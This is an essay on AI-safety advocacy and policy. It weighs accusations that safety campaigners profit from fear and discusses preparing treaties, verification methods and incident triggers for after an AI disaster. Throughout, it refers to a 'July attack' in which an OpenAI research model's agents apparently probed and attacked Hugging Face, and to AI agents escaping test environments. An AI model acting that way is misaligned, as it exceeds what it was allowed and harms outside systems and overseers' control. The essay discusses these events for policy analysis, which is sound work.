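The best-known accusation of profiteering came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *Regulatory capture* is when a company shapes regulation to its advantage, usually at the expense of its competitors. Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

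One way to test the accusation is to ask who would pay for the rules. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 40 per cent from one that earns $50 million. A large company might welcome such a rule because it would burden smaller rivals more. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, and only to models that took at least $100 million of computing to train, so it would burden Anthropic but not a start-up. Open models are a harder case for Anthropic's defenders because they compete with its products, which gives it a commercial reason as well as a safety argument for restricting them. Platformer reports that Anthropic has lobbied for such restrictions, though Amodei denies seeking a ban on the whole category.

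Several critics concede that the people they criticise are sincere. Vice President JD Vance told Amodei's industry to stop "building Frankenstein" if it was so afraid of it. But he also said that everyone he knew thought Amodei earnest, and that "It's not about regulatory capture; he genuinely cares about this", according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses the movement of wanting its own circle to control the technology, but grants that most of its members are "genuinely sincere". Trump went further, writing that people who warn about AI were working for others who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind", according to Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet*. He promised that the public would soon find this out, but offered no evidence.

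Salon (2024) accused Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about AI, of financing the race he fears, pointing out that he put $25 million into Anthropic and led its first large funding round. The accusation raises a fair question about his consistency, but his shares gain value when AI succeeds, and a disaster that turned governments against the technology could make them worthless.

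Talk of danger can benefit people who gain nothing from accidents. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says doomsday arguments tempt the leading companies because "it helps them recruit certain types of folks" (Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*). In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) complains that such talk distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

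Independent campaigners, by contrast, can gain donors, press coverage and invitations from legislators after an accident. After the July attack, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence. The attack gave him an audience for a demand he had already made, as a flood does for a flood engineer.

### What a motive can prove

A claim from someone who stands to gain from it is weaker evidence than the same claim from a neutral person, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose you think an AI incident is equally likely to be serious or trivial. A neutral investigator would call it serious 90 per cent of the time if it was serious and 10 per cent of the time if it was trivial, so her calling it serious should raise your confidence from 50 per cent to 90. A campaigner who gains from alarm might call it serious 90 per cent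 of the time if it was serious and 80 per cent of the time if it was trivial, so his calling it serious should raise your confidence only to 53 per cent. You can nearly ignore his claim, but it gives you no reason to lower your confidence below 50 per cent. To learn more, you need evidence that doesn't depend on his honesty, such as the victim's records.

Disqualifying everyone with an interest would leave few people on either side of the debate. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" after his investment firm had invested in it. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo. Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies pursuing AI, including Nvidia and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order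 to Protect His Agenda*.

People can also draw opposite conclusions when companies seem to act against their own interests. Trump asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and took AI leaders' calls for such rules as a sign of a hoax, while Alexander took OpenAI's costly pause as a sign that the incident was real. Alexander's inference is normally the better one, since people who don't mean what they say tend to avoid making sacrifices for it. Trump's works only if the companies expect the rules to be weak or to hurt their rivals more.

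Motive matters a great deal when an interested party controls the facts. John Orr, an arson investigator in Glendale, California, set many fires in the 1980s and investigated some of them himself. His job put him in a position to mislead everyone else, but it didn't prove that he was an arsonist. A fingerprint on one of his incendiary devices helped to convict him.

OpenAI did not cause the incident deliberately, but for weeks it held most of the evidence about what its agents had done. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a detailed report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had reasons to downplay its negligence and to promote its models, and outsiders could not easily tell which motive was shaping a given statement.

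### What advocates can do about it

Advocates can press for investigations by people independent of both them and the companies. Those investigators would need the original records. The AI researcher David Krueger questioned whether the logs from the July attack were enough to support firm conclusions, and whether anyone could have tampered with them. He was also uneasy that OpenAI seemed to rely heavily on AI in its inquiry. Outsiders can also add to a company's account. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, claimed that OpenAI's agents had started probing Hugging Face for weaknesses almost two months before the attack, according to Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*.

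Advocates can also publish predictions before the events. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables. A forecast with a date and a probability is harder to dismiss as vague. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted by wennerberg, put the chance at maybe 20 per cent that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally, for instance by killing them.

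One such forecast is a weak test. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 1 per cent and the year passes without the predicted event. Shlegeris gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance and the sceptic gave it 99 per cent, so the result favours the sceptic by only 1.24 to 1. If ten independent forecasts like this all failed, they would favour the sceptic by about 8 to 1. Advocates who want a real test should therefore make many forecasts about smaller and nearer events, such as how often agents will break out of test environments in the coming year.

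It would also help if safety advocates corrected errors on their own side. Alexander had guessed that the unreleased model in the July attack was GPT-6. When OpenAI said it was a research prototype never meant for release, he told his readers he had been wrong. Larger corrections are harder because accurate messages are less striking. The protest group Stop AI carries posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of that at more than 10 per cent within a decade, could fairly object that the posters present a possibility as a certainty. Yet wennerberg finds them clearer than Shlegeris's careful message, where the qualifications obscure the danger.

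Safety advocates have a good reason not to exaggerate the risk from AI, even if their warnings are duller as a result. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, warns that expecting the end of the world can make people readier to take extreme action. In April 2026 a man who believed AI would probably end the human race threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Advocates still don't have to hide their sincere estimates of the risk.

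### Who makes a disaster necessary

Advocates can reply that it is the sceptics' standard of proof that requires a disaster, even if sceptics don't want one. If sceptics reject arguments, laboratory tests and harmless incidents as proof, only a harmful incident could persuade them. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, calls the demand for a warning shot circular, because in practice people define a warning shot as whatever would convince them. An early failure will look clumsy or even endearing, like a threat from a small child, so it never seems to qualify.

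The countercharge is fair to someone who keeps moving the standard of evidence, but not to someone who, like Amodei in January, asks for stronger evidence and would accept it from a test. It also doesn't fit the firmest sceptics, for whom even a disaster would hardly count as proof. In the forecasting exercise mentioned earlier, sceptics put the chance of a final catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise it only to 0.25 per cent if escalating AI incidents had killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage, though they may have expected societies to learn from such a disaster.

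Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* reports that AI company leaders have their own reason to fear a disaster, because one horrific accident could turn the public against the whole technology. An article in Just Security supports that fear with figures from nuclear power. It links the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and reports that countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. The accidents probably don't explain the whole decline, since American utilities were already cancelling reactors before 1979.

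This fear of a backlash makes it even less plausible that a company would stage a serious accident to advertise itself. But it doesn't guarantee that companies will be careful enough, because one that cuts corners to finish first keeps the profit and shares the backlash with all its rivals. After an accident, the fear also gives a company involved a reason to hide its part.

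## Preparing proposals for use after an incident

Hospitals rehearse for train crashes without being suspected of wanting them. People who draft AI treaties for use after an accident are more likely to face that suspicion, and there is some reason for it. Hospitals plan to treat the injured, while the drafters plan to use the accident to win something that governments would otherwise refuse.

### Why governments use what is ready

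The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known reason for preparing. He wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should keep alternatives to existing policies available until politicians needed them. In 1953 he had published a case for floating exchange rates, which the major economies adopted twenty years later when the fixed-rate system collapsed. Even people who detest his politics accept the point, including the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls Friedman a monster in *Ideas Lying Around* (2023) but adds that "he wasn't wrong about this".

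Friedman also claimed that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change. The word "perceived" makes this hard to refute, because any successful campaign persuades people that something is badly wrong, which could count as a perceived crisis. The case for preparation doesn't depend on his claim, since ready ideas can matter in a crisis even if governments sometimes act without a crisis.

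John Kingdon explained why readiness matters in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials think they should act on. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists write, criticise and revise, often for years. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and the demands of organised groups. A policy window opens when a change in problems or politics leads officials to look for a proposal, and somebody has to offer them one before they lose interest.

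An AI disaster would immediately change the problem stream, and probably the politics stream too, but it would not produce a draft treaty. Kingdon found that proposals tend to survive among specialists only if they look workable, fit the specialists' values, and seem likely to be affordable and acceptable to the public. Getting a proposal that far takes what he called *softening up*, through speeches, hearings and bills that fail. An AI bill that dies in committee this year may therefore help prepare for a later policy window.

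Advocates can also start with a proposal and look for problems it might solve. In Kingdon's account, people who wanted federal money for mass transit presented transit as a solution to congestion, then to pollution, then to the energy shortage. This wasn't necessarily dishonest, since buses and trains may help with all three. But it explains why people are wary when someone offers a familiar proposal after a new disaster.

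Thomas Birkland, who did much to develop the idea of the focusing event, compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that the response depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for earthquake research and safer buildings, so Congress listened to them after an earthquake. Hurricane policy had few such advocates, and after hurricanes Congress talked mostly about relief. Birkland also noticed that people who benefit from existing policy try to limit what others conclude from an event. An AI company does this when it describes an AI's escape as a fault in one test.

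The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how existing proposals can help legislators act after a disaster. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. After the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress gave up on overriding the states, and in August 1990 both chambers passed the Oil Pollution Act without a vote against it. Legislators who now disagree about overriding state AI laws might settle that dispute just as quickly after a disaster. But Congress still took 17 months to pass the Act, even with years of earlier bills to draw on.

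### From an incident to a signed agreement

Suppose AI agents disrupt payments in several countries for a week, and frightened governments want to limit the training of more capable models. To find out what happened, investigators need records and the power to demand them. Somebody must persuade ministers that the danger extends beyond the model involved, which its maker will say it has fixed. Officials then need a draft agreement. Without one, they will probably announce an inquiry or accept a draft from whichever lobby has one. The agreement needs sponsors in several governments, a way for each government to check that the others comply, and an organisation to run it.

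After Chernobyl, most of these things were in place. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other organises emergency help. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so its experts had texts to work from, and the Soviet Union and the United States were already members. But neither convention changed how anyone built or ran a reactor, and states did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

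The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests, partly because there was no reliable way to identify them from a distance. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Both countries went on testing underground for decades. Soviet leaders also feared spying, so better seismometers might not have settled the dispute, but they would have narrowed it.

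*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, uses COVID as its main cautionary example. The pandemic showed that no organisation had enough authority. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments blamed each other, and each country improvised. Even the later Pandemic Agreement left important matters, such as fair access to vaccines, non-binding or without guidance.

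Preparing only one of these things may not help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators need 2 months to establish the cause of an AI disaster. Drafters then need 6 months to write a treaty, while engineers need 24 months to build ways to check compliance. Once both have finished, governments bargain for 4 months. Writing the treaty before the disaster would save no time, because governments would still have to wait for the engineers.

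| Prepared beforehand | Months from incident to agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 24 + 4 = 30 |
| Treaty text only | 2 + 24 + 4 = 30 |
| Ways to check compliance only | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 |
| Both | 2 + 4 = 6 |

If the policy window lasts nine months, only people who have prepared both a draft agreement and the engineering needed to check compliance will get their agreement adopted. A draft alone saves no time, although it costs far less to produce than the engineering. A more modest agreement, such as a duty to notify other states, might need little checking and so could be adopted much sooner.

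### What preparation for AI consists of

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties that governments could adopt quickly in a crisis. States would agree on the scope and main obligations beforehand, but divide the text into modules so that they could use the parts that fitted the event. Where possible, existing bodies would enforce it. The modules partly address the worry that nobody can foresee which disaster to prepare for, since one on sharing evidence would suit almost any AI accident, although a limit on training would suit only some.

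The main example is an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. No sudden disaster brought the governments together, so this is a poor example of crisis planning, though a good one of patience. It suggests that a draft can be useful even without a disaster.

A weakness of this advice is that it asks rival states to agree on the core of a treaty now, when Wilkinson and colleagues think rivalry makes binding limits close to impossible. They reply that governments can settle a text without committing themselves to it, and can postpone questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty. But those questions are the most likely to delay a treaty after a disaster, so postponing them leaves much of the hard work undone.

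Independent researchers can draft more freely. In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a proposed agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. Even if neither government ever signs it, officials and critics can use the draft to find clauses that won't work while they have time to fix them.

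Ways to verify compliance are useful whenever states want an agreement, whether or not a disaster has happened. Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a deal that forbids training runs above a certain size until safety tests reach a certain standard. Companies such as Lucid are working on ways to check for secret runs. Private groups can start this work before governments do. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The agreement showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its soil.

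Powers to investigate are useful even sooner, because small incidents already happen. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* thought accidents were valuable mainly because they give engineers real failures to study, as air crashes do. He is right that studying failures in detail is valuable, but he concluded that society should muddle through and fix problems as they arise, which is a bad plan if one of those problems could be irreversible.

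Contacts between states can prevent a crisis from growing. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded, and the two governments set up a hotline the next year. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could also help contain a crisis if officials agree on when to use it. Contacts between experts matter too. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues credit informal exchanges between companies and officials with much of the early response, though an independent researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

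WannaCry also shows that a remedy only helps if people use it. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it. A treaty text could similarly be useless after an incident if no minister has read it.

### Deciding before the incident

Some safety researchers want governments and companies to decide now how they will respond to specific events. A company might promise that if one of its agents attacks an outside system without instructions, it will stop training that model until independent investigators have reported. Today the company doesn't know whether the first such agent will be its own or a rival's, or whether the model will be a minor experiment or its most profitable product. It can therefore consider the rule more impartially than it could in the week after the attack, when its executives would be frightened and under pressure from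 investors.

On this view, preparation matters most if it isn't already certain whether governments will respond well or badly to an incident. An incident could lead to careful limits or to a secret military programme, and fairly small differences in who is ready might decide which. That is plausible, but groups who want the military programme can prepare too.

Bank regulation already uses triggers of this kind. Regulators score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, so nobody has to argue for these measures bank by bank.

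Fixed triggers may also help people notice gradual change. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people who saw a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter thought climate change had made more difference than people who saw the same warming as a gradual rise in temperature. People might similarly underestimate the change if AI agents escaped a little more often each year. A rule that requires action after the third escape would give them a distinct event to notice.

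Triggers need careful wording, since one limited to systems in public use would have missed the July attack. Companies may also learn to stay just under a threshold, and some triggers will produce false alarms. A few of these are tolerable. If a pause costs $100 million, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the incident points to a fault that would cause $5 billion of damage, the pause prevents $250 million of damage on average, provided that the company finds and fixes the fault.

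A company can withdraw a promise made in its own safety policy. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable in a race, but it means the commitment weakens as competition intensifies. A law or a contract with outside evaluators would bind a company more firmly than its own policy.

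The same researchers warn that preparing for incidents could encourage them. A group that has spent three years on a plan will be tempted to treat any odd test result as a reason to use it, and in the worst case someone might try to bring an incident about. The researchers say that anyone doing this work should explicitly discourage manufacturing incidents. Such a statement is easy to make, so it can't reassure people much. Campaigners can guard better against exaggeration by publishing in advance what would trigger their plan, because this also makes clear which incidents don't qualify. If they have said that three escapes in a year would justify a pause, critics can object if they call for one after the first.

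### Holding proposals back or pressing them now

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that campaigners should do the same work whether or not they expect a disaster to help them. A reader called Jack_S disagreed in part, writing that if political change comes in bursts, campaigners should keep some things in reserve, including binders of policy proposals to use when there is an opportunity for change. He added that they might also build relationships with officials instead of pushing them for immediate change. Elmore replied that she agreed with all his suggestions and saw no conflict with her essay, since her point was that some of the movement must slowly persuade people beforehand.

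Pushing for a proposal now can compete with preparing it for use after an incident. A campaigner with one meeting with a senator must either ask for a vote or spend the time getting acquainted. Asking too early is risky because a crushing defeat can make a proposal look hopeless and show its opponents where to attack. But a proposal that nobody outside the group has read hasn't gone through what John Kingdon called "softening up", the process of getting people used to an idea before it can be adopted. The group may then discover in the middle of a crisis that a key ally can't support one of the provisions.

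Campaigners can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the text first and pushing for it later. Critics can then improve the draft and officials can get used to it, while the campaigners save their political favours for a moment when they might win. The Chernobyl guidelines followed roughly this pattern. Governments had been able to read them for more than a year before anyone proposed making them binding.

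Nobody should save those favours indefinitely, either. Scott Alexander recalls on Astral Codex Ten that in 2023 some people wanted to delay an AI pause until AI was good enough to help with safety research. He thinks that opinion has aged well, but notes that AI will always be more helpful a year later, so the same reasoning would always justify waiting another year. He also expects a slowdown to take a long time to arrange, which means people must start before they want it to take effect. Both points apply to saving a proposal for a better moment, so a group that does this should decide in advance when it will stop waiting.

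### Opportunism, emergency powers and haste

Naomi Klein made the charge of opportunism famous in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007). She argued that free-market reformers, Friedman among them, had repeatedly used disasters to impose policies while people were too shocked to resist. After Hurricane Katrina, Friedman called the ruin of New Orleans's schools a tragedy but also an opportunity to reform education radically. Klein writes that the school board ran 123 public schools before the storm and 4 within 19 months, when many parents were still living in other cities. Over the same period, the number of charter schools in the city, which are publicly funded but privately run, rose from 7 to 31.

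Economists later found that test scores in New Orleans had risen substantially, but that does not fully answer Klein's objection, which is also about consent. People can reasonably resent a change that others made while they were away, even if it turned out well. An AI treaty that governments signed while hospitals were overflowing would be open to the same objection.

The best reply is that governments will adopt someone's proposal after an incident. If safety advocates refused on principle to prepare one, frightened governments would take a plan from the companies or the armed forces, who would have the same unfair advantage. Klein seems to accept this. Her book *No Is Not Enough* (2017) urges the left to have its own programme ready and includes one, the Leap Manifesto. Her criticism therefore applies most strongly to people who rely on shock because they would lose an open debate.

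The economic historian Robert Higgs raised a different objection in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that governments gain powers in a crisis and give up only some of them afterwards, so each crisis leaves the state larger than it would otherwise have been. He called this a *ratchet*. In 1917, for example, Congress gave the president control over certain financial transactions in the Trading with the Enemy Act. In March 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt cited that law to close every bank in the United States.

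A government that enforced limits on AI would need powers to find out who owned large numbers of chips and how the chips were being used. A later government could use the same powers to spy on critics or to punish the rivals of a company it favored. Supporters of a treaty can't simply promise that the powers will lapse, because they want the limits to last. If an agreement had a fixed end date, each country would spend the final year preparing to race.

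Proposals could treat limits on AI development differently from officials' emergency powers. An official's authority to shut down a data centre without a court order might expire after 60 days, while a limit on training continued subject to regular review. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, with a review every five years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Expiry dates and reviews give people occasions to argue about whether the powers are still justified, though they don't eliminate Higgs's ratchet.

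The USA PATRIOT Act shows what can happen when officials have measures ready and legislators are frightened. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft about a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had wanted some of the powers in it for years, and Congress had removed wider wiretapping powers from an anti-terrorism bill in 1996. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more cautious version, but House leaders replaced it with a different text on the morning of the vote, before most members could read it. Only one senator voted against the final bill, which President Bush signed on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

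Parts of the law did address what had gone wrong. It made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, and the official commission on the attacks later found that barriers between them had contributed to the failure. But the commission did not report until July 2004, almost three years after the law passed. Other parts applied far beyond terrorism. One section let investigators in any federal criminal case search a home and tell the owner later. In the 2013 financial year, only 51 of 11,129 reported requests under this power concerned terrorism.

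Congress had set 16 sections of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, Section 215, became the legal basis for secretly collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a government oversight board found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the mass collection in 2015 and let the expanded power lapse in 2020. The expiry date therefore did some good, but only after Edward Snowden had told the public about the programme.

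The case is awkward for people who favour preparation, because the committee had prepared a better text with support from both parties and still lost. This weakens the argument that the security agencies won because they were readiest, and that others should prepare better next time. A good draft matters less if leaders can swap it for another overnight, so preparation for an AI disaster should include rules about procedure, such as a minimum time for legislators to read an emergency bill. Temporary measures could cover the first few months, with permanent law to follow once investigators have reported.

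### Telling prudence from cynicism

These cases suggest questions to ask about any proposal saved for a disaster. The table applies three of these questions to earlier responses.

| Response | Did supporters argue for it publicly beforehand? | Did it address the cause? | Did it expire or allow review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conventions, 1986 | Yes, as voluntary guidelines | Partly: slow warnings, not reactor design | Members may withdraw |
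| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | In part | In part | 16 sections had an expiry date |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Yes | No | No |

Making proposals public before a disaster answers much of Klein's objection. If campaigners argue for a treaty today, voters can reject the reasons for it while they are calm. Company executives who are planning for the aftermath of an AI disaster could earn more trust by publishing the laws they intend to ask for. But openness is not enough, since the invasion of Iraq was also argued for publicly in advance.

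The invasion fails the test of cause. *If Anyone Builds It* treats it as a precedent for a ban on superintelligence, which might fail the test too. Whether seeking such a ban after a small disaster would be cynical depends on what the campaigners told people. They could honestly say that an accident with a weak system showed how poorly companies understand their models, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous. But it would be dishonest to let people believe that the ban would have stopped a terrorist who used an ordinary model. One useful check is whether the proposal would have prevented or limited the incident and, if not, whether its supporters admit this. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts structured testing, so if its sponsors cited the July attack, they would need to admit that the Act would not have prevented or limited it.

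Expiry dates suit emergency powers better than they suit limits on dangerous technology, so the lack of an end date isn't a flaw in a treaty. The treaty should still have a review date, and people outside the government should be able to see how officials have used their powers. Without that information, legislators will renew something they don't understand, as they did with Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

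It also matters whether the work makes a disaster less likely. Incident reports, ways to verify compliance and a hotline between Washington and Beijing all do, or could. A plan kept unused until after a disaster does not, but writing one doesn't by itself make people cynical, because ambulance crews don't prevent crashes either. It is fairer to ask whether a whole organisation's work reduces the risk than to ask it of a single plan. If a campaign group spends its entire budget on plans for the week after an accident, and turns down a chance to help pass a reporting law this year because it expects to win something bigger after a disaster, people are right to suspect its motives.
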